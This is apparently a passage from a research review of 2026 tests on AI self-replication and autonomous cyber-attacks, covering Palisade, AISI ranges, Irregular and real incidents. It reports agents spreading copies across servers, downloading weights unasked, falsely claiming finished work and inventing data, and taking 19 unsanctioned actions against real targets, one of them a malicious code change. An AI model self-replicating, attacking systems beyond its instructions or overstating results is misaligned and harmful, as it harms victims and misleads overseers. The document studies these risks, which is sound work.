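The Qwen models copied themselves, and Palisade tested whether the copies could make more. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine in the chain and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In most of these runs, Palisade's software started each new round from a saved state. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a rented server in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. Palisade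 then stopped it. The servers were real, but Palisade had rented them, put a flaw in each target and arranged for every copy to find its next target under the same name, so the agent did not have to search the internet for a victim or pay for a machine.

Outside experts were not especially alarmed. O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that malware has copied itself for decades, though he knew of no case in the wild that used a local language model. The weight file in Palisade's tests was about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, and a company that monitors its network traffic has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that large.

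Smaller models would be easier to move. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether such models could spread across cheap household devices. They reported that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and the largest models may have trillions.) GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence. The test network was eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, and GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials.

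量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese-language article about the study, reports that GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters on the devices. Models of that size could not join up the steps in these tests, so the installed copies probably could not have carried on by themselves. The researchers had also left the devices without a password or login. They called the results an upper bound for that reason and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

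Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher. He complained that the researchers' software launched the programs, that the prompt told them to spread, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). All of this is true, so the study isn't evidence that models would try to spread without being told to, or that they could get into a secured device. It matters less for Zhou and Freeman's main question, which was whether a model can set up another model on unfamiliar hardware once it is inside.

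A third project from 2026 has a similar design. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs those models on the victims' graphics processors, according to Clark in *Import AI 467*, an AI research newsletter.

Over the same period, two leading developers gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Palisade's researchers write that Anthropic's policy originally made replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not delay releases.

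### What failing or passing the parts can establish

AISI argued that a model that can't do all the RepliBench tasks likely can't replicate autonomously, but that doing them all doesn't show that a model can. METR had used the same reasoning in 2023, when it chose tasks that it considered easier than replication so that failure would be evidence that a model couldn't replicate.

The 2026 results support the warning about passing. Zhou and Freeman's small models could do many of the steps separately but couldn't complete the sequence. In Palisade's tests, an earlier Qwen model with 35 billion parameters took full control of the target in 36% of the runs it didn't refuse, but never produced a working copy.

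The other half of the argument, from failure to inability, holds only for the routes on the list, as AISI acknowledged by limiting the claim to the breakdown it was using. An agent that can't do one of the listed tasks may find a way to replicate that doesn't require it. Some of Palisade's agents, most often Claude Opus 4.6, worked out that the Qwen weights were on a public website and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from the first machine to the second. Nobody had suggested this. An agent built on an open-weight model therefore doesn't have to get past the exfiltration defences that stopped models in RepliBench. Those failures are still evidence of inability for a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

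The identity check has the same weakness. An agent may have to pass it to open an account and rent a server, but not to break into one, and neither Palisade's agents nor GLM-5.2 had to prove who they were. A human accomplice with an account could also get an agent past the check. An agent may not even need a server. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a page of text would take it roughly half an hour. The researchers had installed the model themselves, but the hardware it ran on would not have appeared on a list of powerful rented machines.

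A model can also fail a task it is able to do. AISI saw models claim to have finished without doing anything, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue once they noticed the environment was simulated. In the Trends Report, AISI added that it may be underestimating what models can do, since it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always build special software around them. METR found that the version of GPT-4 OpenAI released completed a few more of the 12 tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at replicating. In Zhou and Freeman's study, small models got another model running in 45% of cases in the first generation, and in as many as 84% in later generations, after earlier copies had left them notes.

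Failure in a test is the best evidence of inability when every route to replication requires the step that failed. Almost every route requires getting a model running on an unfamiliar machine. The exception is a copy that consists only of the agent's program and still calls a company's model over the internet, which the company can cut off. Getting a model running was one of the weak points in RepliBench in 2025, and most of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's runs in Palisade's tests failed at this step. But the step is getting easier. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, and they projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 at the whole replication sequence by the end of 2026.

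Whichever route a model takes, the copy also has to survive once people start looking for it. RepliBench includes tasks on keeping access to machines, but nobody was defending Palisade's targets or the simulated devices, so nobody yet knows how long a copy would last against a competent administrator.

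## Cyber ranges: completing an attack on a simulated network

Each machine in Palisade's replication tests had one easy flaw, and an agent that found it could take over the machine. A company network is harder to attack because an intruder who gets into one computer usually still has to reach the few computers that matter, through accounts with different rights and network sections with different access rules. In a cyber range, testers give an agent a goal inside a simulated network and let it work for hours or days without help.

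At the start of 2026, no publicly released model had completed either of the two ranges AISI was then using. In November, an OpenAI model completed a much harder range in all 12 runs. Models clearly became much more capable, but how much of that ability would carry over to a real network depends on the test conditions.

### From puzzles to chains of steps

Evaluators also test hacking skill with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

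A puzzle tests particular skills in isolation. The agent knows there is something to find, and it can forget everything it did once it has the flag. In a range, the agent has to plan. It must decide which machines to look at, notice when an approach isn't working, and keep track of what it has learned, because something it finds on one machine may only become useful many steps later on another.

The Last Ones, an AISI range, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The agent starts without login details and completes the attack by extracting sensitive data from a protected database. AISI counts 32 steps in the attack and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes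 nine milestones that group the steps, so that a failed run still gets a score for how far it went.

Small error rates compound over a chain this long. Suppose an agent completes each step with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the run. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then *p*^32. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step finishes about 19% of its runs, and one that is 98% reliable finishes about 52%. An improvement of three percentage points per step, which would be hard to detect in a set of puzzles, nearly triples the share of completed attacks.

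The real relation is looser than this, mainly because agents can recover from errors. If an agent can retry each failed step once, and the retry is as likely to work as the first try, then a 95% success rate per step becomes 99.75%, and the share of completed runs rises from 19% to 92%. Alternative routes have a similar effect, since an agent that can't get into one machine may reach the database through another.

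Retrying a step doesn't help when the agent lacks the skill to complete it. One such step can stop every run, even if the agent never makes a mistake on the other 31. The number of steps is also partly the designers' choice, since they could have counted two short steps as one. So the calculation can't be used to forecast a model's score on a range from its score on puzzles, but it does explain why completion rates can jump within months while the underlying skills improve more gradually.

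### Results on The Last Ones

AISI first studied seven language models on two ranges, The Last Ones and the industrial range Cooling Tower. It later described Mythos Preview as the first model to complete each range, so none of the seven can have completed either one from start to finish.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

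These figures imply that the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, since the three complete runs account for 96 steps. If every step had been equally likely to end a run, a model with a 30% completion rate would have averaged only about 12 steps in its failed runs. Mythos Preview's failures came later on average, perhaps because the later steps are harder or because runs reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. The model's performance was still improving with more tokens at that limit.

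UK AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) and reported that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. With only ten runs per version, a gap at least this wide would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally able. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one never did, so the improvement is probably real.

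Press reports differ on how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones. The Decoder reported 2 completions in 10 runs when AISI first published results for the model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which covers AISI's later round of results, gives 3 in 10. The later figure is preferable, although a difference of one run is not meaningful with only 10 runs.

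The checkpoint matters more for comparing the two companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 also performed about as well as the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first, but the newer version finished twice as many runs as GPT-5.5.

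Most of the conditions in this range made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had given the agent initial access to the network, which an outsider would have to gain first. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms on a defended network. AISI had also deliberately left a weak route for it to find. The token limit, however, made the attack harder, since a real attacker with more money could let the agent run for longer.

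AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion than this. The finding still applies to many real organisations, because many small companies have weak security and nobody monitoring their network.

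### Cooling Tower and sabotage

Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in power plants and factories. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs.

The earlier version had failed every time, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack the machinery. In any range, a failure early in the chain can hide what the model could have done later, and a zero on the later steps may only mean that the model never reached them.

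The newer version's completions are more informative. They are the clearest evidence from AISI's ranges about sabotage of physical systems, because the attack ends at the computers that control equipment rather than at a database. They show that a model told to attack can sometimes get from an office network to an industrial control system and complete the attack there, at least when nobody is trying to stop it.

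Damaging a real plant would take more than that. Many plants have separate safety devices that shut a machine down when it leaves its normal operating range, and operators who can notice a problem and switch to manual control. An attacker also needs to know what a particular machine does and which change would harm it. The chance of wrecking a real power plant is therefore lower than the 30% completion rate on Cooling Tower. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that an AI model can't reach the controls of a weakly defended industrial site.

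The results of 3 in 10 on both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also show how hard it is to compare ranges. If steps were independent, finishing 30% of runs would require about 96% reliability per step on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, but only about 84% on Cooling Tower, which has seven. Either the steps in Cooling Tower are harder or each contains more work.

### Zero Energy

AISI expected its next range, Zero Energy, to last. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its machines run automated protection.

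The main difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI didn't deliberately build in an attack path. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model can find one by itself in a network that experts have already reviewed for weaknesses. The agent's only goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and it received no hints about how to do so.

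Planting a route through the network guarantees that an attack is possible. Without a planted route, a failure is ambiguous, because the network might be secure. A success is then stronger evidence of ability than on the earlier ranges, because the agent found a route that the testers had tried to rule out.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models on 1 December:

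| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long.

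The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate under these conditions could be as low as about three-quarters. Even that would be far above any success rate seven months earlier on The Last Ones, a much easier range. Running the model cost $168 for a typical solution, which would deter almost nobody.

Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses about its systems, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It is a more powerful way to recover than retrying a failed step, because an agent that can work out a new route doesn't depend on a fixed list of steps, which is also why the chain calculation fits Zero Energy poorly.

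GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a network that the other two models got through, so the network can be broken into. The failure doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol is incapable of the attack, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Tests of single skills would not have predicted such a wide gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the same two models on isolated challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. Yet on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Part of the explanation is that GPT-6 Astra had reached the maximum score on the isolated challenges, so they could not measure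 how much better it had become.

### "Critical" capability

AISI said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

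Zero Energy is relevant to the second definition. The agent was given only a high-level goal and found its own way in without help. It is more debatable whether the network was a "hardened target", since hardening can mean anything from careful configuration to a full security team on duty. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on what it called fully hardened targets. AISI's and Irregular's findings are consistent if Zero Energy was hardened by the standards of an ordinary well-run company and Irregular's toughest targets were harder still. Results on a simulated network can't show whether the first definition is met, because it concerns real systems. Tests on real software are better evidence for that.

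### Which conditions made the attack easier

The conditions of the Zero Energy test did not all push the result in the same direction.

| Condition | Effect on the estimate for a real network |
|---|---|
| No security team watched or responded | Overstates success where a team is on duty |
| A setup error gave access to internal systems | Overstates success for an outside attacker |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what users can do with the public product |
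| One Windows security feature was off, and updates dated from before September 2026 | Overstates success on a fully updated network |
| The goal was administrative control | Overstates completed harm, because theft or damage would take further steps |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The agent had no internet access | Probably understates, because it couldn't look anything up |
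| AISI used limited budgets and no human helper | Understates what a well-funded attacker could do |

The lack of active defenders probably matters most. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system looked at the alerts, cut off a suspicious machine or changed a password during a run.

The chain calculation applies to detection as well as to failure. If defenders have a 2% chance of catching an agent at each of 32 steps, even an agent that never makes a mistake gets through uncaught in only about 52% of its runs. The retries that raised completion from 19% to 92% in the example above would also give defenders more chances to notice the agent. An agent that works through a network by trial and error for 15 hours may therefore lose much of its advantage when a competent team is watching, although many organisations have nobody on duty at night.

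Irregular's results suggest that evasion may have improved less than attack. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, yet they scored 52% and 51% on Irregular's isolated evasion challenges. Those challenges were not a live contest with a security team, so the scores don't measure how often defenders would catch either model. Still, they are a reason not to assume that success on an undefended range carries over to a defended network.

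A misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems from the beginning, without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network, though they still had no login details. AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. For organisations that rely heavily on their outer defences, the results overstate the threat from an outside attacker.

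An AI agent that a company runs on its own computers normally starts with a foothold inside the network, so it would not have to break in before attempting to take over more of it. It often also has login details, which the models in Zero Energy lacked. The setup error spoiled part of the test of outside attackers, but it made the test more relevant to agents that misbehave inside a company's network. AISI plans to test the two cases separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

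The safeguards affect who can use a model's abilities more than they affect the abilities themselves. AISI stressed that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. OpenAI tightened the safeguards before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it reserves a more permissive version for security specialists it has vetted and continues to monitor.

The range's goal was also narrower than the harms people worry about, because an agent can gain administrative control of a research network without stealing or destroying anything. The remaining steps may be easy, since an administrator can usually read and delete files. But Palisade's agents often took over a machine and then failed to get a copy running on it, so the steps after gaining control can also be hard. Zero Energy did not test whether the models could keep their access for weeks or carry large amounts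 of data out unnoticed.

Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for networks that resemble the range, because AISI's budget was limited and better software around the model or a skilled human partner would probably improve the results. It doesn't hold for a network with a good security team, because no run included one, and a model's success rate there could be lower than its rate on Zero Energy.

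The results show how quickly an estimate of ability can go out of date. AISI had specialist help and months to prepare, but the models solved its hardest range the first time AISI used it. The institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts during 2026.

### Attacks made on instruction

AISI tells the model to attack, so a range measures its capability, not its propensity to attack unprompted. We can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record whether it would attack a network on its own initiative in one job out of ten or in none out of a million.

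The Astra models skillfully pursued a goal they had been assigned, as a model must to do well on any hard task, so their resourcefulness does not show that they wanted to break in.

When an agent goes beyond what the testers asked for in a range test, its actions can still be evidence of propensity. In its tests of July 2026, for example, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Testers have to count such actions separately from completions, because a model can complete the range without exceeding its instructions, or exceed them and fail.

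## Tests on real software and attacks directed by people

AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, but it built the network and chose what ran on it. An agent that succeeds there might do worse against software that specialists have spent years checking for flaws, or against an organisation that did nothing to prepare for the test. Evaluators have tested agents against heavily checked software by giving them real products to attack. Much of the public evidence on unprepared organisations comes from attacks in which people chose the victim and AI agents did most of the work.

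### Real products with no planted flaws

FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's benchmarks, has agents attack phones, databases, browsers and other products that people use. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, every model gets the same product and settings, the same goal, and the same starting position, which includes its tools, access and budget. The goal might be to read a protected file or see a phone's contacts. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the agent where to look. To prove it has reached the goal, the agent must produce hidden text that it could not otherwise have seen.

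Irregular counts a challenge as solved only when the model reaches the goal, and it records the discovery of a real flaw as partial progress. A real flaw doesn't help an attacker if the flawed code doesn't run in the product as people install it, if the attacker has no way to reach that code, or if exploiting it gains nothing useful.

In September 2026, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 challenges, which it had sorted into four bands by expected difficulty.

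| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none solved | none solved |
| All 226 | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The same two models did far better on purpose-built tasks. Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's isolated challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. On the company's longer scenarios, which require an attack from start to finish, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. The purpose-built and real tasks are not matched, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder real products are. But a model can evidently get a perfect score on one set of purpose-built tasks and still fail on most real ones.

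The difficulty bands were only a rough guide. Sol did about equally well in the lower three, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Because the challenges have no planted flaw, nobody knows beforehand how hard each one is, so Irregular interprets results across the whole set rather than single challenges. The zeros in the Elite band are also ambiguous, since some of those products may have had no flaw that led to the goal.

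Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, just under 10%. Sol later solved 15% of a different set. Real products receive updates and secret flaws may become public, so Irregular accepts comparisons only within one dated version of the benchmark. Comparing Astra's 86 of 226 with Sol's earlier 19 of 197 would suggest a fourfold improvement, but the like-for-like improvement is about two and a half times.

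The products are real, but some test conditions favour the agent. In one challenge, Astra broke into a common browser after Irregular had switched off one of its main protections, and an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's computer. No one defended the products during the tests, though Irregular says it can add alarms and monitoring to later challenges.

### Hardened targets

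Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own tests seem to contradict the second finding. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes expert-led assessments in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. These results contributed to OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model.

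According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but investigators then found that the version under test lacked some of the finished product's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. If the investigators had not checked, the result would have had the same weakness as a success on a range with a setup error.

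The two companies' findings can both be right. Irregular's fully hardened targets may have been tougher than OpenAI's, and an expert leading an assessment can pick a promising target and let the model keep going, while a benchmark fixes the target and budget beforehand. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can sometimes break well-protected software, but not how often it would succeed on a target that somebody else had picked. Irregular's results suggest that it would rarely succeed on such a target.

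### Familiar flaws and new ones

Astra scores much higher on ExploitBench, which tests known flaws, than on FrontierCyber. ExploitBench consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and must turn it into a working attack. According to Epoch AI, a model earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it gains, and full marks for being able to run arbitrary code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol, both without the public product's safeguards.

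OpenAI worried that the perfect score might partly reflect memory. Once a flaw is public, a fix usually follows, then articles that explain the flaw and sometimes a complete working attack. Any of this may end up in the training data of later models, giving them help they wouldn't have with a flaw nobody has written about. Adapting a known solution to a particular machine still takes skill, but the score doesn't distinguish what the model worked out from what it remembered.

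OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved a full attack 39.0% of the time and Sol did so 5.5% of the time.

Memory probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 100% to 39%. Experts know or strongly suspect that the flaws in ExploitBench permit a full attack, but OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws in its new test may not. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that about 60–70% of the 898 known flaws in their larger benchmark permit one. If the share were similar in OpenAI's new test, Astra would have succeeded in about 60% of the cases where success was possible. The remaining gap of about 40 percentage points could come from memory, from harder flaws or from chance, since the new test has only 20 flaws.

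Sol's score also dropped because the new test counts only full attacks, while ExploitBench gives partial credit. A limit of 300 turns per run lowered the score further. Sol reached 11.5% when fewer of its runs hit the limits, which reduces Astra's lead on new flaws from sevenfold to a little over threefold. That lead is still large, and memory is a much less likely explanation for it because both models faced flaws that had only just become public.

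For some kinds of harm, the contaminated score is a suitable measure, because many organisations install updates late and an attacker who remembers an old flaw can use it against them. Recent flaws can be just as useful. In one challenge in Irregular's earlier assessment, Sol noticed a repair that the product's developers had published 55 minutes before the run began, and solved the challenge within five hours of its publication. Users received the repair four days later. But for judging whether an agent could get past up-to-date defences, the result on new flaws is a better guide, and FrontierCyber is better still, because OpenAI told the models which flaw to exploit in each case.

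### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An agent that attacks a system on its own must find a flaw and then build an attack that uses it. A model can improve at one of these without improving at the other. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better at both. Epoch AI checked this claim against the public evidence in June and found good support for only one of the two improvements.

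Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is above the trend, so its jump was almost certainly real, though the size is uncertain.

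Benchmarks for finding flaws could no longer separate the best models, because their scores were too close to the maximum. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 well-known organisations had publicly registered. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The increase may partly reflect the money spent, because the programme included up to $100 million of credits for using the model. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

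The clearest evidence against a big advance by Mythos Preview comes from curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This is only one library, and a new model can't find much in code where other tools have already helped remove most of the flaws. The result does suggest that the earlier tools were good. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

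GPT-5.5 could also find the most severe flaws that Sol found in Irregular's first assessment, which fits Epoch AI's view that older models could already find many flaws. Irregular's second assessment used the same challenges, and Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. According to Irregular, Astra's successful runs also cost much less than Sol's if both models have the same price per token, so higher spending is not an obvious explanation. The ability to find flaws therefore also seems to have improved by September 2026.

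### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the attackers got into about 10% to 20% of their targets.

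This is a rough figure for the campaign, not a success rate for Claude. Anthropic banned the group's accounts over ten days as it investigated, which may have cut some attacks short. It also could see only the part of the operation that used Claude.

A low success rate per target can still be enough for a spy who is content to break into any one of many organisations. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of getting into at least one of 30 targets is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. An agent trying to copy its own weights would have only one target if only its developer held them.

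Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a way in, building the attack and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the next step. People also picked the targets, authorised the use of stolen login details and decided which data to take, so Anthropic's description of the attack as "largely executed without human intervention" is fair only for the hours worked.

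Claude also made mistakes that would have mattered more without the operators. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent working alone might base its next steps on a password that never worked. This obstacle is probably smaller now, since the Astra models reached the goal on Zero Energy after working for many hours with nobody checking their claims.

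The campaign suggests that gains in purpose-built tests carry over to live targets, at least when people direct the attacks. Anthropic had already seen cyber capabilities double in six months in its evaluations. After the campaign, it wrote that it had expected these capabilities to keep developing, but that the speed and scale of the change stood out.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

A year later, on 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents went through ordinary software from outside suppliers, the kind companies use for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral ran the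 test under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses in the company's systems.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems. It said that they never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on reporting by The Washington Post, adds that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' tools. If so, the 12 hours in the headline don't include those failed attempts.

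The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good practice in security research. OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026) records that former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body, founded Cathedral to use AI in American military cyber operations, and that it raised $160 million. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts, because an alarming result helps Cathedral promote its business and a harmless one suits Anthropic.

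Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside software that connects to a company's systems is a difficulty for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better (凤凰网).

Even by Anthropic's account, agents got into a real, monitored organisation that knows more than most about AI attacks. They got in through its suppliers' software, which a test range built around one company's network may not include. The defenders responded quickly, but the agents had already seen confidential data. Cutting off access can't undo that, although it can stop a rogue copy from running.

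The intrusion is weaker evidence about whether a model could exfiltrate weights. Cathedral's agents didn't reach the weights, but the programme's rules limited what the agents could do, and the weights may not have been their goal. A Claude model working inside Anthropic might also start with access that an outsider would first have to gain.

### Who chose the target

In both cases, people had decided whom to attack and why before an agent started work. If the spies had chosen 30 other organisations, Claude would presumably have worked on those instead. The number of targets therefore reflects what the spies wanted and had the resources for, and can't be used to estimate how often Claude would start an attack unasked. The spies had also told Claude that they worked for security firms and needed its help with defensive testing. Irregular likewise sets the goal of every challenge in FrontierCyber.

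The espionage campaign does give some evidence about a narrower propensity, which is how readily a safeguarded model helps people who lie about their purpose. Claude helped the attackers for long enough to get them into several organisations. But nobody can calculate how often it helps without a count of the requests it refused, and agreeing to help with what looks like authorised work is very different from choosing to attack.

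Human direction also makes it harder to estimate what the agent could have done alone. The operators chose the targets, threw out false findings and decided when to go further, which an unsupervised agent would have had to do itself. Without the operators, the 2025 Claude model would probably have got into fewer of the 30 organisations.

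## Attempts on real targets that failed: the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026

In late July 2026, agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations that nobody had told them to attack. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models 122 times in total across the two. Each agent had a typical goal for such tests, such as finding a protected piece of data inside a simulated network.

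According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, two choices were central to what followed. AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests at the time. With internet access, the agents could reach outside systems without escaping the sandbox that separated them from AISI's own systems, and none tried to break out of it.

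On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test machine. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test.

### Counting runs and counting actions

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
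|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
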